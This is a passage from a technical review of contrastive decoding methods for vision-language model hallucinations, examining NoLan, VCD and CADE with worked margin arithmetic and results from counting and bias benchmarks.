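| 75% | above 90% | Yes |
| 90% | above 98.8% | Yes |
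| 95% | above 99.7% | No, the cut-off deletes the true answer |

The cut-off sets a separate limit, since it deletes the true answer once $M$ falls below −2.3.

The model errs when the image's evidence is weaker than the prior. Even in the ideal case, where the degraded run returns exactly the prior, VCD with $\alpha = 1$ corrects the error only if the evidence is more than half as strong as the prior.

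*NoLan* describes a real case of agreement between the runs. A picture shows six dwarfs in front of Snow White, and LLaVA-1.5 13B answers "seven" whether or not it receives the picture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the margin of "six" over "seven" is −3.0 with the picture and −3.2 without it. The corrected margin is

$$2 \times (-3.0) - (-3.2) = -2.8$$

and the answer is still "seven". The image moved the margin by only 0.2, when it would have needed to move it by more than 1.6. A contrast strength above 15 would flip the answer on paper, but the cut-off deletes "six" anyway, because its probability is only 5% of that of "seven". Without the cut-off, such a large multiplier would be fragile. At $\alpha = 16$ the corrected margin would be just +0.2, and an error of little more than 0.01 in the degraded run's margin would undo it.

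### A stronger contrast when the runs agree

*NoLan* compares a run with the image to a run without it and treats agreement between them as a warning sign. For LLaVA-1.5 7B on the random COCO questions of POPE, the paper measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the output with the image from the output without it. KL divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. It averaged 1.20 for right answers and 0.46 for wrong ones.

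Some of this gap could come from the clear run's confidence alone. If the text-only run splits its probability evenly between yes and no, so that the prior favors neither answer, a clear run that is 95% sure diverges from it by 0.49, and one that is 65% sure diverges by 0.05. But the divergence from an even split between two answers can't exceed 0.69, so an average of 1.20 means that the text-only run often gave little probability to the answer the image supported.

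The wrong answers in this sample were mostly denials of objects that were present, not hallucinations in the usual sense. In a companion test, *NoLan* tested whether LLaVA's vision encoder could detect the object in the questions that LLaVA got wrong. The encoder was 83% accurate, and the paper concludes that the language side is mainly to blame. However, the printed precision and recall imply that about 82% of these questions were about objects that were present, so a detector that always reported the object would have scored about the same. They also imply that when LLaVA affirmed an absent object, the encoder correctly rejected it only about 15% of the time.

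This may also explain why Bendre and colleagues found nearly equal shifts on true and false yes answers, since *NoLan* pools both kinds of error, most of which are missed objects, and uses no image for the contrast, instead of a noised one.

From these divergences, *NoLan* derives a rule that strengthens the contrast when the runs agree. If $g$ is the average of the KL divergences in the two directions, the contrast strength is

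$$\alpha = 0.8\left[\tanh\!\left(\frac{1}{g}\right) + 1\right]$$

The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows, so $\alpha$ stays between 0.8 and 1.6. Putting the average divergences into the formula gives an $\alpha$ of about 1.45 for right answers and 1.59 for wrong ones, so the two are treated only slightly differently.

The cap also means that the rule can't correct the cases that motivated it. Even at $\alpha = 1.6$, the degraded margin must be below $1.625M$ for the answer to flip. In the dwarfs example, the corrected margin would be −2.68 instead of −2.8. *NoLan* describes no plausibility cut-off of its own, so "six" would remain a candidate, but it would still lose. Compared with a fixed strength of 1, the rule can correct at most the narrow set of additional errors where $M'$ lies between $1.625M$ and $2M$.

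The results fit this arithmetic. Across 27 combinations of model, photo collection and question set, a text-only contrast with $\alpha$ fixed at 1 raised POPE accuracy by an average of 4.8 points, and the adaptive rule added another 0.4. Raising the fixed $\alpha$ to 2 or 3 brought no general improvement. On the random COCO questions, LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 86.5% with $\alpha$ at 1 and 86.0% with $\alpha$ at 3.

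The paper reports these gains over direct sampling and gives no greedy baseline. The next table adds the greedy scores that Yin and colleagues found for LLaVA-1.5 7B on the same COCO questions.

| Decoding | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.3% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| Text-only contrast, $\alpha = 1$ | 86.7% | 85.6% | 83.2% |
| *NoLan*'s adaptive rule | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.8% |
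| Greedy decoding, no second run | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.6% |

The adaptive rule and greedy decoding also led to similar rates of yes answers. On the random questions, the model answered yes for 76.1% of the present objects and 2.1% of the absent ones with the adaptive rule, and for 76.3% and 2.1% with greedy decoding. The figures come from different papers, and the prompts may differ, but almost all of this model's gain seems to have come from less random sampling. The 13B model may be an exception, because it reached 88.7% on the random questions with the adaptive rule, two points above the greedy score in the other paper.

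On Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a newer model, the adaptive rule raised accuracy from 83.7% to 88.6%. The reported precision and recall imply that the rate of correct yes answers rose from 68% to 84% and the rate of false yes answers from 0.5% to 6.4%. The model had been answering no too often, so the rule improved its accuracy even though it produced about twelve times as many hallucinations.

*NoLan* also claims an average lead of 16 points over M3ID on the 7B model, but this comparison is doubtful. The M3ID scores that *NoLan* lists under LLaVA-1.5 are identical to those Favero and colleagues reported for an older LLaVA.

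### A weaker penalty when the runs agree

*SDGBiasBench* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach to agreement. The benchmark concerns the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. A model receives satellite images, often with street-level photos and figures such as a sanitation index, and must choose a range for something like access to electricity. Given only the question, the models strongly favoured certain answers. For example, LLaVA-1.5 7B almost always picked the most optimistic option for questions about infrastructure or education.

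Their explanation of why contrastive methods sometimes achieve little is close to the flip condition. When the prediction from all the inputs is close to the prediction from the text alone, the contrast is weak and noise can easily outweigh it. Their example is harmless because the prior happens to match the truth.

Their method, CADE, compares several runs with different inputs. It scores each answer $a$ as

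$$\log p_{\text{image}}(a) - \alpha_i \log p_{\text{context}}(a) - \eta \log p_{\text{question}}(a), \qquad \alpha_i = \alpha(1+\lambda K_i)$$

Here $p_{\text{image}}$ averages the two runs that include the images, $p_{\text{context}}$ comes from the figures and the question, and $p_{\text{question}}$ comes from the question alone. The disagreement $K_i$ is the KL divergence between $p_{\text{image}}$ and $p_{\text{context}}$. The penalty on the context therefore grows as $K_i$ increases, whereas *NoLan*'s contrast would shrink.

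Both rules make some sense. Agreement may be a symptom of a dominant prior, as *NoLan* assumes, but a contrast has something to amplify only when the two runs disagree. Neither adjustment adds much in practice. In tests of CADE on LLaVA-1.5 7B, the context penalty raised accuracy from 30% to 45%, and making it depend on disagreement added one percentage point. The penalty on the question-only answer then added six points, and a confidence gate added one more.

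CADE's formula also behaves oddly when the runs agree completely. In VCD, the weights on the two runs sum to 1, so identical runs leave the answer unchanged. In CADE, if all three distributions equal $p$, the score becomes $(1-\alpha-\eta)\log p(a)$. The best settings for LLaVA-1.5 in the tests were about 0.7 for $\alpha$ and at least 1.0 for $\eta$, which makes the multiplier negative. With these settings and probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% in every run, CADE would choose the 20% option, although Lin and colleagues describe the correction as weak when the runs agree.

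Rejecting the answer favored by the language prior can still raise the score on this benchmark. Most of the questions offer three options, and LLaVA-1.5 had a baseline score of 30%, slightly below chance, so its prior was favoring wrong answers. Running CADE with images from unrelated places would show how much of the gain depends on the correct image.

CADE's confidence gate keeps any answer whose probability exceeds a threshold, so it prevents such reversals above that threshold. For LLaVA-1.5, accuracy levelled off at a threshold of about 0.9. In the dwarfs example, "seven" has a probability of 95%, so the gate would keep it, much as VCD's cut-off does.

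### How often priors override what a picture shows

Ordinary photos can't show how often the prior decides the answer, because the usual answer is generally also right. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 554 pairs of images that differ in one count, such as an ordinary rabbit and a rabbit with four ears. An image generator produced the pictures, and people checked each pair. Volunteers correctly answered 98.9% of the questions about ordinary images and 97.5% of those about altered ones.

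The 16 models in the study averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. They gave the usual count for 39.1% of the altered images and some other wrong count for 11.4%, so habit accounts for about 77% of the errors. Random sampling can't explain the errors of the 14 open models, which used greedy decoding. The errors also aren't confined to old or small models. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%, and Gemma-4-31B, among the best on altered images, reached 64.6%.

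Models were much worse at noticing something missing than something added. They gave the usual count 64% to 67% of the time when the picture lacked an expected part, such as a dog's fourth leg, compared with 22% to 36% when it had extra parts. The missing dwarf is an example of the harder case, though dwarfs are separate figures and not parts of one animal.

The most important result for contrastive decoding is that accuracy hardly changed when Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the subject's name in the question with a generic term, such as "animal" for "parrot". The model evidently recalls the usual count because it recognises the parrot in the picture. A text-only run with only "animal" in the question to name the subject can't draw on the same prior, so it would lack the clear run's bias and fail as a negative control.

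Suppose, with invented numbers, that a parrot has three legs and the clear run scores "two" higher than "three" by 1.0. The question uses the word "animal", and the text-only run scores the two numbers equally. The corrected margin of "three" over "two" is $2 \times (-1.0) - 0 = -2.0$, which is worse than the clear run's margin of $-1.0$. If the degraded run instead used an image of the parrot with its legs hidden, it might score "two" higher by 2.5. The corrected margin would then be $2 \times (-1.0) + 2.5 = +0.5$, and the model would answer "three".

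The study includes the reverse of this control, which keeps the counted parts sharp and blurs everything else. This made the subject harder to recognise and raised accuracy on the altered images by 4.3 points. Telling the models that counts might be unrealistic also added 4.3 points, and letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8. The main experiments don't include contrastive decoding, but the images and their region labels would be well suited to testing the hidden-legs control.

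Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, studied real pictures with conflicting cues. In their example, women play soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and the model must complete the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach." They call an answer biased if the model gives the same wrong word with and without the image, which is the case where the language prior decides both runs.

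They then asked the models questions about the picture. In biased cases, the four models in this comparison confirmed the true activity 64% to 93% of the time and linked it to the right people 74% to 89% of the time. But they rejected the misleading alternative, such as women playing volleyball, only 16% to 30% of the time. When the image had corrected the text-only answer, the same models rejected the alternative 53% to 61% of the time.

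A general tendency to say yes could explain the low rejection rates overall, since "no" was the right answer only to the questions about the alternative. It can't easily explain the gap between the two groups of cases. The models often recognised the soccer but failed to rule out the volleyball, so the picture held some evidence for the right answer and also something that seemed to support the wrong one. Subtracting a text-only run would leave the false visual evidence in place.

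Fang and colleagues also looked at items where five models answered all the questions about the picture correctly. When the text-only run gave its own word at least 99 times the probability of the correct one, the models still completed the caption correctly in 90% to 96% of cases, compared with 93% to 98% when the prior was weaker. Fang and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that the prior can override evidence the model has already recognised. The difference is in the expected direction for all five models, but most of the groups contain fewer than 200 items, and the high scores suggest that a strong prior rarely overrides the picture once the model has understood it.

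Odds of 99 to 1 correspond to a text-only margin of −4.6. If the prior is stronger than this, VCD's cut-off is stricter than the flip condition at $\alpha = 1$, so the cut-off could still remove an answer that meets the flip condition.

Two tests come close to measuring what contrastive decoding does in such conflicts. The more direct one uses Tang and colleagues' set of LLaVA-NeXT's own failures, described earlier, most of which VCD left uncorrected. The other is *NoLan*'s experiment on HallusionBench, which includes pictures altered by hand. On the benchmark's 430 hard questions, LLaVA-1.5 scored 38.8% with sampling, 35.6% with a fixed contrast and 40.7% with the adaptive rule. Compared with sampling, the fixed contrast got 14 fewer questions right and the adaptive rule got 8 more, differences that could easily come from random variation in sampling. *NoLan* doesn't report results for the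 altered pictures separately.

### Whether the evidence is still inside the model

Even when the model answers wrongly in both runs, its internal states may contain evidence from the image that doesn't reach the output. Contrastive decoding works on output scores, so it can't recover evidence that has no effect on them.

Alzahrani and colleagues looked for such evidence in the models' attention. Attention to the counted parts was 35% higher in Qwen3-VL-8B and 20% higher in Gemma-3-4B when the models answered correctly. Increasing attention to those parts raised accuracy on altered images by an average of 3.3 points across 14 models. They conclude that the evidence was partly available but underused. However, the gain is modest and most of the errors remained, even though they chose the best of 12 settings for each model and gave the method the locations of the counted parts.

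Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, reports evidence that looks much stronger. Zhang applied the logit lens, which Bendre and colleagues also used, to the models' errors on POPE's adversarial questions. The correct answer ranked first in at least one middle layer in 74.5% of the errors for LLaVA-1.5, 91.0% for Qwen2.5-VL and 68.5% for InternVL3.

When the model wrongly answered "no", a middle layer favoured "yes" in 95% to 100% of cases, but when it wrongly answered "yes", a middle layer favoured "no" in fewer than 5%. The middle layers therefore favoured "yes" in almost every error, whether or not the object was there. The high overall rates mostly reflect the share of each model's errors that were wrong "no" answers. For hallucinations, the logit lens showed almost no sign of the right answer.

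The logit lens can miss evidence that the model holds, because it finds only what already resembles an output word. Bendre and colleagues trained a classifier, which can learn to use any pattern in the internal state, and it could read an object's presence from LLaVA-1.5's middle layers with high accuracy. The model may therefore hold information about the object in a form that doesn't yet favour "yes" or "no".

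Zhang also tested whether the middle-layer signal affects the final answer. He took an internal state from a question the model had answered correctly and inserted it while the model processed a question it had got wrong, one with the opposite correct answer. At each combination of layer and position, the answer flipped in none of 50 attempts for LLaVA-1.5, none of 44 for Qwen2.5-VL, and at most one of 50 for InternVL3.

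Zhang concludes that the encoded answer isn't causally active, but with samples this small, a true flip rate of 7% to 11% remains possible. Each insertion also replaced the state at only one input position, so later layers could still use the original question and image information at other positions. The experiment makes it unlikely that a single middle-layer state determines the answer, but the evidence could still act through many positions at once.

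### What agreement between the runs can mean

The two runs can agree because the model ignored the image, because it used the image but the prior outweighed it, or because the prior and the image both support the right answer. *NoLan*'s theory doesn't separate these cases. It defines a hallucination as an answer that hardly depends on the image, and treats a small divergence between the runs as a sign of one. By that standard, the correct answer "seven" would be suspect for a picture of all seven dwarfs, because the prior supports it too.

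The invented margins below show why the output scores can't settle the matter. Each margin is the score of "seven" minus the score of "six".

| Picture and cause of agreement | Prior in the clear run | Image's contribution | Clear run | Degraded run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six dwarfs, and the model ignores the image | +3 | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| Six dwarfs, but recognising the story strengthens the prior | +5 | −2 | +3 | +3 |
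| Seven dwarfs, and the degraded run exaggerates the prior | +1 | +2 | +3 | +3 |

VCD returns +3 in every row, whatever the contrast strength. The answer is wrong for the first two pictures and right for the third, and a reader cannot tell from the two runs which answers are wrong.

The control would separate the rows better if the degraded run always returned the clear run's prior. The degraded run's margins would then be +3, +5 and +1, and the contrast would be zero for the ignored image, favour "six" in the second row and favour "seven" in the third. But VCD with $\alpha = 1$ would still answer "seven" in the second row, with a corrected margin of $2 \times 3 - 5 = +1$, because the evidence for "six" is less than half as strong as the prior.

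On ordinary pictures, agreement is usually a good sign. If one picture in a hundred has an unusual count and models behave as they did in the counting study, they would give the usual count correctly for about 907 of 1,000 pictures and wrongly for about 4. A rule that treats every agreement as suspicious would be wrong far more often than right, although the 4 errors could matter a great deal to someone using the model to look for anomalies.

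Telling the cases apart requires another measurement. Alzahrani and colleagues could see when a model ignored a change because they had two versions of each picture. Fang and colleagues asked about the true and the misleading activity separately, which required knowing the right word in advance. Neither a second version nor the right word is available when a model is in use, but a third run could hide only the region that the question concerns. If hiding the dwarfs didn't change the scores for "six" and "seven", the model probably hadn't been counting them. A change would show that the dwarfs had some influence, but someone would still have to count them to know whether "seven" was right.
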